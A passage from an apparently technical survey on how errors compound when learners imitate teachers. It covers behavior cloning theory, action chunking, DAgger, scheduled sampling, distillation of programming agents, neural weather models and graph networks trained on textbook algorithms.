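A procedure that branches may have no useful L. The Collatz procedure, for example, halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. It reaches 1 from 26 in 10 steps, but from 27, which differs only in the last binary digit, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. But an error too small to change the result of any comparison leaves the path unchanged, which is one reason to round the state to discrete values after each step.

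### Why a stable system does not protect the learner

A procedure whose state has several components can damp errors in one direction and magnify them in another. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) use this to show that cloning can fail badly on control problems that look easy.

The earlier guarantees for discrete actions assume that the learner can usually choose exactly the teacher's action. This is unrealistic for real-valued actions. Simchowitz and colleagues give a class of functions that a learner can estimate to within about 1/n from n examples, but the learner has zero probability of predicting the exact value at a new point. The one-step error rate is therefore 1, so the quadratic bound is vacuous.

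Their problems are benign in every other respect. The teacher is smooth and deterministic. The system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance shrinks exponentially over time, and this holds both when the teacher is in control and when a fixed sequence of actions plays out with no feedback. Even so, for any method that returns a "simple" policy, there is a problem in the family on which the extra cost is at least

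C × min(1.05^H · εₙ, 1/(ML²))

where εₙ is the error achievable on the teacher's own states with n recordings, C is a constant, and L and M limit how steep and how curved the learner's policy can be. A simple policy is smooth, looks only at the current state, and adds no randomness except noise that is the same in every state. Ordinary regression onto the teacher's actions produces such a policy. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

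The core of the proof is a pair of small linear systems. With the free parameter of the construction set to 0.4, they are

A: p′ = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, q′ = −0.6p + 0.2q + v

B: p′ = −0.9p + 0.6q + u, q′ = 0.2q + v

where p and q are the state, u and v are the actions, and a prime marks the next step. In A the teacher plays u = −1.4p − 0.6q and v = 0.6p. In B it plays u = 0.9p − 0.6q and v = 0. Either way the result is p′ = 0 and q′ = 0.2q.

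If the recordings start with p = 0, p stays at zero, and the teacher's actions in both systems are u = −0.6q and v = 0. The recordings are therefore identical, and they don't determine which system the learner is in or how it should respond when p is not zero. Suppose the learner's rule is u = kp − 0.6q. Each step then multiplies p by k + 1.4 in system A and by k − 0.9 in system B. p shrinks in system A only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system B only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes the size of p grow by 15% a step in either system, and an error of 0.001 passes 1 after 50 steps.

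System A is stable when left alone because a positive p pushes q negative, and q then pulls p back. The recorded action −0.6q cancels that pull. This is safe for the teacher because it also corrects p directly, but a learner that copies the recordings learns only to cancel the pull.

A learner could clone a purely linear teacher perfectly, so the full construction adds an opening step in which the teacher's action is a complicated function of the state. The learner can only estimate that function, so p ends up slightly different from zero. Any smooth policy is approximately linear near the origin, so the argument also applies to neural networks.

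Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on one of these hard systems. As training continued, the networks' error on held-out recordings fell, but they performed worse in rollouts. Random actions did better than every trained policy because they left the system's own stability intact.

This is a worst-case result, and it depends on the system's dynamics being unknown. If they were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable. When a network imitates an algorithm, the dynamics are usually known, since the network's output becomes the next state. But standard training does not test how the network responds to errors in directions absent from the recordings, so the same failure can still occur.

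Policies that are not simple can avoid compounding error. Suppose the system is either p′ = 2p + u or p′ = −2p + u, and the learner doesn't know which. A rule u = kp multiplies p by k + 2 in the first system and k − 2 in the second, so p at least doubles in size at each step in one of them. A learner that alternates between u = 2p and u = −2p cancels p exactly within two steps. A learner that chooses between them by coin toss has an even chance of cancelling p at each step, and otherwise multiplies it by 4. Starting from an error of one millionth, p reaches about 1 after 10 steps, but only in one run out of 1,024. If the loss from an error is capped at 1, the expected loss at that point is about 0.001.

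This may partly explain the success of diffusion policies in robotics. These policies generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so they can put probability on two opposite corrections. They did better than plain regression in the experiments, but Simchowitz and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. The toy policies above also rely on knowing that the multiplier is 2.

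If the system is unstable when left alone, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on error that grows as 2^H, up to a cap, where H is the horizon. The bound holds for every learner that has only the teacher's recordings, including learners with memory and arbitrary randomness. The construction needs a state with about 43 components for a horizon of 100.

### Committing to several actions at once

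Robotics researchers often use action chunking, in which a policy outputs a block of future actions that the robot carries out before it observes the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that action chunking can remove exponential growth in error. The total squared error of a rollout is then at most a constant times the squared error on the teacher's runs, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

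The destructive loop in the two-system example requires the learner to observe its own drift and respond wrongly at every step. During a chunk, the learner gets no feedback, and the system's stability shrinks the drift. As an invented example, suppose that one wrong response can enlarge an error tenfold and that the system, left alone, shrinks errors by 20% a step. After 11 steps without feedback, the error would be 10 × 0.8^11 = 0.86 times its original size, so each chunk ends with a smaller error than it began with. L in the recursion is then below 1 from chunk to chunk, even if it is above 1 from step to step.

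The guarantee requires that the system be stable without feedback and that the policy's actions not change too sharply with the state. Each chunk must also consist of the actions of some controller that is stable in some model of the system, even an inaccurate one. Finally, the robot must execute enough of each chunk, so predicting sixteen actions and executing only the first does not meet the conditions. The number of actions it must execute grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

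Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate, while the number of actions the network had learned to predict mattered much less. The arm meets the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy outputs. HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance.

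### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For systems that are unstable on their own, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the teacher's actions during some of the recorded runs, but at each step they record the teacher's action without the noise. In the two-system example, noise would push p away from zero, and the teacher's response would show whether the right coefficient is −1.4 or 0.9.

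The squared error of a rollout is then provably at most proportional to the horizon times the squared error on the mixed recordings. The system may be unstable, but the teacher must be able to stabilize it. The system, the teacher and the learner must all be smooth, and the noise must be small enough for that smoothness to matter. The noise doesn't have to reach every possible state. The learner's mistakes enter the system through its actions, so noise in the actions pushes the state most strongly in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest.

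Some recordings should stay free of noise, because in a nonlinear system noisy runs drift away from clean ones, and a learner trained only on noisy runs can keep an error that more data does not remove. The theorem assumes an even split between noisy and clean runs. On HalfCheetah, the exact proportion mattered little once there were enough noisy runs, but recording the noisy actions as targets was catastrophic, which agrees with the earlier result on teachers that make slips. With clean targets, the learner performed as well as methods that go back to the teacher after watching the learner, and it needed only one round of data collection.

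### Learned weather models

Neural weather models offer some of the best measurements of how errors grow in a long rollout. Such a model takes temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a global or regional grid, predicts their values a few hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. The atmosphere is chaotic, so even a perfect update magnifies some differences between states.

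Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, write the recursion for this case as

eₜ ≈ (J_g + J_ε)eₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The matrix J_g describes how the real atmosphere stretches small differences, J_ε is the learner's error in reproducing that stretching, and εₜ is the new one-step error. The sum J_g + J_ε takes the place of L, with a separate value for each direction.

The version of the model that did best over the region around Taiwan had an average error in near-ground temperature of 0.6 degrees after 6 hours, 1.1 after a day, 2.1 after four days and 2.6 after a week. The error grew about fourfold while the lead time grew 28-fold, so the average error did not grow exponentially. Part of the reason is that a forecast can hardly be more wrong than the weather of a random day from the same season, and error growth slows near that limit.

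Covariate shift appears after a single step. Cai and Lin trained a small classifier to distinguish the model's one-step predictions from real ERA5 states, and it was almost always right, although the maps look identical to a person. They also found that a model predicting the distant state in one jump accumulated error more slowly than one taking many steps. They attribute the gap to propagated errors, but a one-jump model can also lower its average error by predicting a blend of the possible outcomes, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of propagation.

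In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for two years, or about 2,920 six-hour steps, far past their intended range. They recorded when the highest or lowest value of any variable began to grow exponentially. They also added strong random noise to the starting state and tracked the gap between the noisy and clean rollouts, which comes close to measuring L directly.

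| Model | First exponential blow-up in any variable tested | Gap after noise in the starting state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | None in two years | Settles at a constant |
| SFNO | None in two years | Settles at a constant |
| Pangu | None in two years | Settles at a constant |
| DLESyM | None in two years (two variables) | Grows rapidly |
| GraphCast | Day 274 | Grows exponentially |
| GenCast | Day 71 | Grows rapidly |
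| AIFS | Day 16 | Mixed |
| FuXi | Day 10 | Grows rapidly |
| FourCastNet | Day 8 | Grows rapidly |

GraphCast and AIFS first created too much detail at small spatial scales, and the errors then spread to larger scales. Aurora removed unrealistic detail so effectively that it produced plausible weather even when it started from a picture of a cat.

However, the noisy and clean rollouts settled at a constant distance from each other instead of converging, so Aurora damps errors that make a state implausible as weather but keeps errors that turn it into different but plausible weather. When Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora the atmosphere of 1 January with the date 1 June, its forecast moved to June conditions within days. Like the number a in Newton's method, the date supplies correct information at every step. A small version of Aurora trained without the date stayed stable but lost the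 seasons. Pangu, which also has no date input, collapsed into an unchanging state.

Lehmann and colleagues then found that the small version remained stable when they changed its attention windows, normalization or number of atmospheric levels. A model's one-step error only moderately predicted how well it reproduced the seasons over four years. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) likewise reports that the ranking of weather models changes as the forecast gets longer, and that these changes are more closely tied to the training method than to the architecture.

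Multi-step training is the most important training method here. The model runs on its own output for several steps, and the loss counts the error at each. A one-step loss measures only d, but a two-step loss also measures how much of the first step's error remains after the second, so minimizing it favors a smaller L. Cai and Lin found that multi-step training lowered the one-week temperature error around Taiwan from 3.03 to 2.90 degrees. Adding random noise to the inputs instead gave 2.69, and their own method, which trains the model on its own one-step predictions, gave 2.61. Over Europe, noise helped less than multi-step training did.

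Some of the gain comes from blurring. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a weakened storm spread over both tracks. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained a model on four-step rollouts and found that its errors at long lead times fell, but its forecasts lost fine detail and resembled an average over many possible forecasts. Larger training budgets also reduced rollout error out to ten days, but the improvement began to level off at the largest budgets.

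The German weather service had to choose between low error and detail for its operational model, which Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) describe in *AICON*. The service first tried multi-step training on a coarse version, with eight steps of three hours. This version had lower average error than the service's physical model for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics, but it weakened features smaller than about 1,000 km. The service dropped the method and trained the high-resolution model, in use since March 2026, on single steps only. That model does better than the physical model on most surface variables in the first days and worse on surface pressure after about day two.

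The conflict may be weaker for models that produce a range of possible forecasts, because they don't have to average over storm tracks. *FGN*, one such model, was trained on rollouts of up to eight steps. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that this helped, but that the model also forecast skillfully without it.

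## Training the learner on the states it reaches itself

Adding noise to the teacher's actions lets us record some of the states that a learner's mistakes lead to. A more direct remedy is to run the learner and record what the teacher would do in the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues based their algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) on this idea.

### How DAgger works

1. Record some runs of the teacher and clone a first learner from them.
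2. Start new runs. At each step the teacher acts with probability β, and otherwise the current learner acts.
3. At every state in these runs, record what the teacher would do there, whoever actually acted.
4. Add the new pairs of state and teacher action to all the earlier data, and retrain on everything.
5. Repeat with a smaller β. After N rounds, keep the learner that does best in validation runs.

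If a slip turns a total of 341 into 3,412, as in the earlier example, DAgger adds that state to the data with the correct next total as its label.

The mixing in step 2 is optional. Early learners make mistakes that later ones won't, so letting the teacher act some of the time keeps the data from filling with irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the teacher acts only in the first round, often did best.

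One experiment with DAgger used a racing game with a track that floats in space. The learner imitated a human player's steering, using a linear function of the screen pixels. When trained only on the human's recorded laps, it kept falling off the track. Adding more laps did not help because they were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which collected one lap per round, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

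### Why the bound is linear

Retraining changes the learner, and a changed learner visits different states, so it isn't obvious that the process ever settles. The proof that it does treats training as a repeated game. In round i the current learner πᵢ suffers a loss ℓᵢ(πᵢ), its rate of disagreement with the teacher on the states that πᵢ itself visits. The next learner is the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far. For suitable loss functions this is a "no-regret" strategy, which means that

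(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The left side is an average, so at least one learner has a loss no higher than the right side. That learner agrees with the teacher on the states it reaches itself, which cloning cannot guarantee.

The second half of the proof turns this error rate into a cost. Let eₜ be the learner's chance of a wrong action at step t of its own rollout, and e the average over the run. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the teacher the rest. Going from t − 1 to t changes who acts at a single step, so it adds at most u × eₜ to the expected cost. Adding up these changes from t = 1 to t = H gives

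extra cost ≤ u(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H) = ueH

With e = 0.001, H = 100 and u = 2, the bound is 0.2 steps, compared with 10 steps for a cloned learner with the same error rate on the teacher's states.

The two error rates may differ, though. DAgger's e covers the unusual states that learners reach, so it is small only if some policy can match the teacher there too. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uH, even with unlimited data in each round. Finally, the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so the result can serve as a guide for them but is not guaranteed to hold.

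When u is close to H, the bound ueH is roughly eH² again, so DAgger does not improve the bound's dependence on the horizon. This happens in a running sum, where even a perfect teacher cannot repair a wrong total. DAgger can still lower e by teaching the learner to add correctly from unfamiliar totals, but it can't restore information that the state has lost. In Newton's method, u is small because the method damps errors.

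### When the teacher is a program

A program used as the teacher can label each state by running one more step, which avoids the need for a person to label every state by hand. In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, the learner played Super Mario Bros. and the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned learner often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger collected those states, and the learner got past the obstacles. It covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

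That planner computes a new plan from any state it receives. Many textbook algorithms instead depend on their earlier steps being correct, so their labels can be useless after a mistake.

Bubble sort copes well with a wrong swap. It sweeps through a list, swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order, and stops after a sweep with no swaps. Given 2, 3, 1, it should leave the first pair alone. Suppose the learner swaps them, giving 3, 2, 1. The program continues from there to 3, 1, 2 at the end of the first sweep and 1, 2, 3 at the end of the second. It finishes in three sweeps, as it would have without the mistake, and every label along the way helps to sort the list. (If the learner had instead overwritten the 3 with another 2, the program would sort the damaged list perfectly and the 3 would still be missing.)

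DAgger works badly for binary search. Suppose the target is 11 in a list of the numbers 1 to 16. The state is the range that could still contain the target, and each step compares the target with the middle of the range and discards one half. The first step should give 9–16, but the learner writes 1–8. From there, the program produces the labels 5–8, 7–8 and 8–8, then reports that 11 is not in the list. Each label follows the program's rule, but none leads back to 11, so DAgger would train the learner to continue a failed search.

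The remedy is a better teacher, such as a binary search that checks whether the target is still within its range and starts over if not. This teacher would give useful labels in both cases, and a wrong step would add about one extra search.

### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

Ross and colleagues also tried DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the learner read a word letter by letter and used its guess for the previous letter as an input. It got 82% of letters right without that input, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger.

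The same covariate shift occurs in text generation, where researchers call it exposure bias because training exposes the model only to correct prefixes. To reduce it, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed choosing at random, for each token in training, whether the network receives the correct previous token or one that it generated itself. The probability of receiving the correct token falls as training goes on.

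Their speech-recognition experiment shows how large the gap can be. The network assigned a sound label to each short slice of audio.

| Previous label supplied in training | Error rate given the correct previous label | Error rate in a rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always correct | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Correct 90% of the time, falling to 50% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Correct 25% of the time, falling to 0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
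| Always the network's own | 34.6% | 35.8% |

(The two columns come from different test sets, so small differences between them mean little.)

The network with the best one-step accuracy did worst in a rollout. Bengio and colleagues suggest this is because the same label usually lasts for several slices, so a network that always receives the correct previous label can do well by copying it and making little use of the sound. Copying the previous label resembles the behavior of the self-driving car that kept braking because it had just braked.

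In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Training only on the network's own words gave a score of 11.2, because an untrained network's words are too poor to learn from.

Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling changes the prefix but keeps the recorded next token as the label. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that it can therefore converge to the wrong distribution even with unlimited data. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" each make up half of the training texts. When the recorded text is "New York" but the network generates "Los" as the first word, the label is still "York", so the network trains on "Los York". If the network generates half of the first words used in training, it will eventually follow "Los" with "York" a quarter of the time. If it generates all of them, it will ignore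 the first word when predicting the second. DAgger's teacher would label "Los" with "Angeles" instead.

Such a method had helped to win a captioning competition, and Huszár guessed that this was because training had stopped before the flaw took full effect.

When a learner imitating an algorithm makes an error, the right label for its next step depends on what its input includes. In the running sum from the first section, the learner wrote −4 instead of −3 and then received 12. The recorded next total is 9, but a DAgger teacher given only the −4 and the 12 would answer 8. If the learner's input is also just those two numbers, the label 9 trains it to add incorrectly. If its input includes all the numbers so far, 9 is correct and trains it to recompute the total instead of adding to its last one, while 8 would train it to preserve the error.

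### On-policy distillation

A large language model gives a probability for every possible next token after any text. On-policy distillation uses this to train a second model, the learner, which is usually smaller. The learner writes a response, the first model (the teacher) computes next-token probabilities at each position in that response, and training moves the learner's probabilities toward the teacher's. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) traces the method to a 2024 paper by Agarwal and colleagues.

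The usual loss at each position, as *OPRD* (2026) gives it, is the reverse KL divergence

Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the learner's and the teacher's probabilities for token v, and the sum is over all tokens. If the learner gives probability 0.5 to a digit that the teacher gives 0.001, that digit alone contributes 0.5 × ln 500 ≈ 3.1. A token that the teacher likes and the learner ignores contributes almost nothing. The loss therefore punishes the learner for doing things the teacher wouldn't do, and it is more tolerant if the learner drops some of the teacher's alternatives. For a procedure with one right answer per step this seems a reasonable trade.

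Huszár had already argued for using this direction of the divergence when the goal is realistic output. Computing it was impractical at the time because it requires the true probability of whatever the model generates, which a collection of texts can't provide. A teacher model's probabilities serve as a substitute.

*Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) warns that the teacher's next-token predictions are still unreliable after some of the prefixes that learners write, which is the same problem as in binary search. In another variant, the model acts as its own teacher, with an expert demonstration or a reference solution added to its input when it plays that role. *CV-OPD* (2026) cites evidence that this can leak the answer and encourage after-the-fact justifications in place of reasoning.

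Training this way also takes longer, because the learner has to generate new text throughout. *DistillLens* (2026) found that on-policy methods gave better results than training on a fixed set of teacher outputs but were usually slower. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to reduce exposure bias without sampling from the learner.

### Two studies of programming agents

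A programming agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of turns, and its state includes the whole history of the run. Two recent studies adapted DAgger to such agents and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A run succeeds if the agent's change to the code passes the project's tests.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, first measured the covariate shift. They ran the teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and learners already cloned from it 50 times each on ten tasks, and converted the history at each turn into a vector. The distance between the learner's histories and the teacher's dipped over the first ten turns or so, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then rose more slowly.

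Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner start a task and hand over to the teacher at a random turn between 0 and 30. The teacher receives the learner's history as if it were its own. In one run, the learner failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found it, fixed it and submitted the change. The researchers kept only runs that passed the tests, and trained the learner only on the teacher's part of each.

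The cleanest comparison uses 32-billion-parameter learners and nearly equal amounts of data. The learner solved 31.2% of the tasks before this training, 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete teacher runs, and 40.0% when trained instead on 2,000 complete teacher runs and 961 corrected ones.

Two details of the training method mattered about as much as the corrections. When training also included the learner's part of each run, the score fell to 31.8%, which removed nearly all the benefit. Without a filter for repetitive behavior, such as reading files 20 or more times in a row, the score fell to 36.4%. Some repetitive runs still passed the tests, and the learner copied their repetition.

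This method only partly follows DAgger. Once the teacher takes over, it steers the run back toward the kind of states it reaches on its own, so the later labels are for states that ordinary recordings already cover. Lauffer and colleagues also collected corrections from one fixed learner rather than collecting new ones as the learner changed, and they acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee doesn't apply.

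Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the teacher or the learner is chosen at random to act, and the teacher's probability of being chosen falls over training. The teacher labels every turn, including the learner's. The teacher had 30 billion parameters, and the learners had 4 and 8 billion. The learners trained on about 2,300 programming tasks and were tested on 466 of the 500 issues, because the other 34 would not build.

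| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One switch from learner to teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixing turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat the best baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 points with the smaller learner (about 18 of the 466 tasks) and 3.6 points with the larger. The sampling error of a single score is about two points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The reinforcement-learning row is not a fair comparison because that learner trained on only 293 tasks.

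Li and colleagues attribute DAgger's advantage over on-policy distillation to a better start. A weak learner acting alone soon reaches hopeless states, where the teacher has nothing useful to label. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4B DAgger learner solved 20% of a 100-task subset, while the distilled one solved 13%. DAgger also needs only the teacher's actions, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

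The divergence measurements support the covariate-shift explanation for cloning's weakness. On the learner's own states, the cloned learner's divergence from the teacher fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as cloning continued. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

Neither study varied task length, so the gains could come from error growing more slowly with the horizon or from fewer errors at every step.

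A learner can outperform its teacher when a program filters the teacher's labels, because the labels that remain are better than the teacher's typical work. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write test programs for chip designs. The learner wrote several drafts, the teacher tried to repair the worst one, and a simulator measured how much of the design each repair exercised. Only the best repair went into the training data, and only if it improved enough on the draft. As the learner got better, it began to supply repairs as well. The final 4B learner had a pass rate of 69.2% on the benchmark, compared with 63.9% for its 30B teacher.

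### The theory that finds no advantage

Foster and colleagues' worst-case theorem also applies to interactive learners, which seems to leave little room for these gains. With one rule shared across steps and a reward of up to one point per step, their bound for DAgger is of order uH log |Π| / n, against H log |Π| / n for cloning. DAgger's bound is therefore no better unless u, the most points a wrong action can lose, is much less than one. When each step has its own rule, DAgger avoids an extra factor of H in the bound for cloning, provided that it can recover from mistakes with little loss of reward.

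The theorem rules out a method that beats cloning on every class of policies, but another method could still do much better on particular classes. The agent experiments also fall outside the theorem's assumptions in at least one important way, because a 4B model probably cannot reproduce a 30B model exactly. Cloning's guarantees are weakest when the learner cannot match the expert (misspecification).

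Foster and colleagues describe two further ways in which interaction could help. First, a teacher could score each possible action by how much it would hurt performance, instead of just naming the best one. They construct a problem where these scores make learning arbitrarily easier, but only if the learner can ask about states it reaches itself. A program can often compute such scores with little computation by continuing to run from each alternative. The second way is deliberate exploration. Suppose one state would reveal which of two possible teachers the learner is copying, but neither teacher ever goes there. Recordings will never include that state and DAgger is not designed to seek it out, but a learner that does can identify its teacher after a few runs. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived.

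### A step that training never teaches

DAgger corrects a learner that does well on the teacher's states but badly on the states it reaches itself. Some learners fail on the teacher's states too. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan built a very simple task on which this happens.

The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Several arms lead out from a central node, and each is a chain of numbered nodes. The model receives the central node, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of all the connections. It has to write out the path from the center to the goal. The easy way is to trace the chain backwards from the goal, since only one connection leads into each node.

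Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct path so far and predicts the next node. From the second node on, it can always predict correctly without using the goal, by finding the connection that leads out of the previous node and copying the node at its other end. Only the choice of arm requires planning, so once the model has learned this shortcut, that choice provides the only remaining training signal for planning. Choosing correctly requires chaining several backward look-ups, and a partly correct chain earns no credit. With c candidate operations for each of l look-ups, the model has to search among c^l combinations.

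Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same size, the models found the right path about as often as picking an arm at random would. When given a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

This failure produces different success rates from compounding error, though the two can look alike in a rollout. With five arms, the first step is right 20% of the time and the later steps are nearly always right. Average step accuracy is therefore about 80% on a path of 4 nodes and 96% on a path of 20. From these averages, the p^H formula would predict success rates of 41% and 44%. The true rate is about 20% in both cases, because nearly all failures happen at the first step and a longer path adds only easy steps.

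DAgger would not help here because the learner fails at the central node, which every recording already includes with the correct label. After a wrong turn, the learner is on an arm with no way back, so the teacher cannot provide a useful label.

Changing the training targets or inputs did help. When the models wrote the path backwards from the goal, each step became a simple look-up and they learned the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct path during training, which removed the shortcut by making the models predict every node from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the nodes near the goal first, but on most graphs they couldn't fit even the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that hiding the path did not work consistently.

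The recordings in this task contain the answer but not the computation that finds it. If they also included the backward search, placed before the answer, each look-up would be a separate training target.

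## Graph networks trained to run textbook algorithms

In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train networks on step-by-step recordings of textbook algorithms run on small inputs, then test them on larger inputs, where the algorithm usually needs more steps. If performance falls, errors may have accumulated over the longer run, or the network may have learned a wrong rule that fit the short runs.

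### Breadth-first search as message passing

Most of these learners are graph neural networks, which keep a vector of numbers for each node of a graph and update it using messages from other nodes. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with breadth-first search, which starts at a source node and visits the nodes one connection away, then those two connections away, and so on. The algorithm outputs a pointer from each node to its parent, the node from which the search reached it.

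The network has three parts. An encoder turns each node's inputs (here its index and whether it is the source) into a vector. A processor then repeatedly applies one message-passing step with the same weights. In each step, a node collects the messages sent to it, typically keeps the largest value in each position, and combines the result with its own vector. After the last step, a decoder scores every pair of nodes and picks each node's most likely parent.

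One message-passing step is enough for one step of the search. Let rᵢ be 1 if the search has reached node i and 0 if it has not. The update is

rᵢ(t + 1) = max(rᵢ(t), the largest rⱼ(t) among the neighbors j of i)

In a graph with the connections A–B, B–C, B–D and D–E, the set of nodes reached by a search from A starts as {A} and grows to {A, B}, then {A, B, C, D}, then all five nodes. These sets are the hints, and the network learns to predict the current one after every step. The update does not depend on the graph's size or the step number, so a network that learned it would work on graphs of any size.

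In many designs, the network takes its predicted hint and the hidden node vectors as input to the next step, so both carry the state forward. The network can round the hint to a yes or no for each node, but the hidden vectors usually stay unrounded.

### The CLRS and SALSA-CLRS benchmarks

Most of the field's results come from a benchmark that Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. It is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the standard textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The researchers started from 94 algorithms and data structures in the book and kept 30, including sorting, searching, shortest paths, string matching and geometry. They left out problems with numerical answers, so a shortest-path task requires the path but not its length. They converted inputs that are not graphs into graphs.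 In sorting, for example, each number is a node, and the answer is a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order.

Networks usually train on inputs of at most 16 nodes and are tested on inputs of 64. The usual score is roughly the share of output elements, such as pointers, that the network gets right. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, raised the average over the 30 algorithms from 52% to 76%. Their network scored 99.7% on breadth-first search and 96% on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, but 78% on insertion sort, 48% on depth-first search, 31% on heapsort and 0.5% on quickselect, which finds the k-th smallest number in a list. Later designs that round the whole state after every step score 100% on several graph algorithms.

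A test at 64 nodes gives little evidence about very long runs, but the usual CLRS networks cannot handle much larger graphs because they pass a message between every pair of nodes, or about 2.6 million messages per step at 1,600 nodes. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) keeps four graph algorithms from CLRS, adds two, and sends messages only along the connections of the input graph. Training still uses graphs of at most 16 nodes, but the tests use graphs of up to 1,600.

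They also tested three kinds of graph, two of which show how input size and horizon differ. Erdős–Rényi graphs connect nodes at random, and a breadth-first search crosses one with 800 nodes in about four steps. Delaunay graphs are flat meshes of triangles, where the same search takes about 17 steps. The table gives scores for one network, PGN, after training on small Erdős–Rényi graphs without hints.

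| Algorithm | Erdős–Rényi, 16 nodes | Erdős–Rényi, 1,600 nodes | Delaunay, 1,600 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 98.9% | 40.3% |
| Depth-first search | 74.2% | 25.8% | 35.4% |
| Dijkstra | 99.6% | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 97.3% | 71.9% | 66.8% |
| Maximal independent set | 99.6% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| Eccentricity (whole graphs correct) | 100% | 64.6% | 0% |

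On breadth-first search, a hundredfold increase in graph size barely lowered the score when the search stayed short. The score fell by more than half on the Delaunay graphs, where the search is longer. Those graphs also differ in structure from the training graphs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of steps. On the maximal independent set algorithm, whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size, the score fell little on either type of graph.

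On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 800 nodes, the three networks that Minder and colleagues tested correctly identified 98 to 99% of nodes' parents in breadth-first search, but they got every parent right in only 0.2 to 4.6% of graphs. This is like the gap between step accuracy and task accuracy, with nodes in place of steps.

### What teacher forcing does

Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress. Their original training method used scheduled sampling at a fixed rate, giving the network the correct hint with 50% probability at each step. Without this teacher forcing, the training loss tended to grow without bound along a run, because some hints are numbers with no upper limit, and a network that re-encodes its own wrong number at every step can quickly magnify the error.

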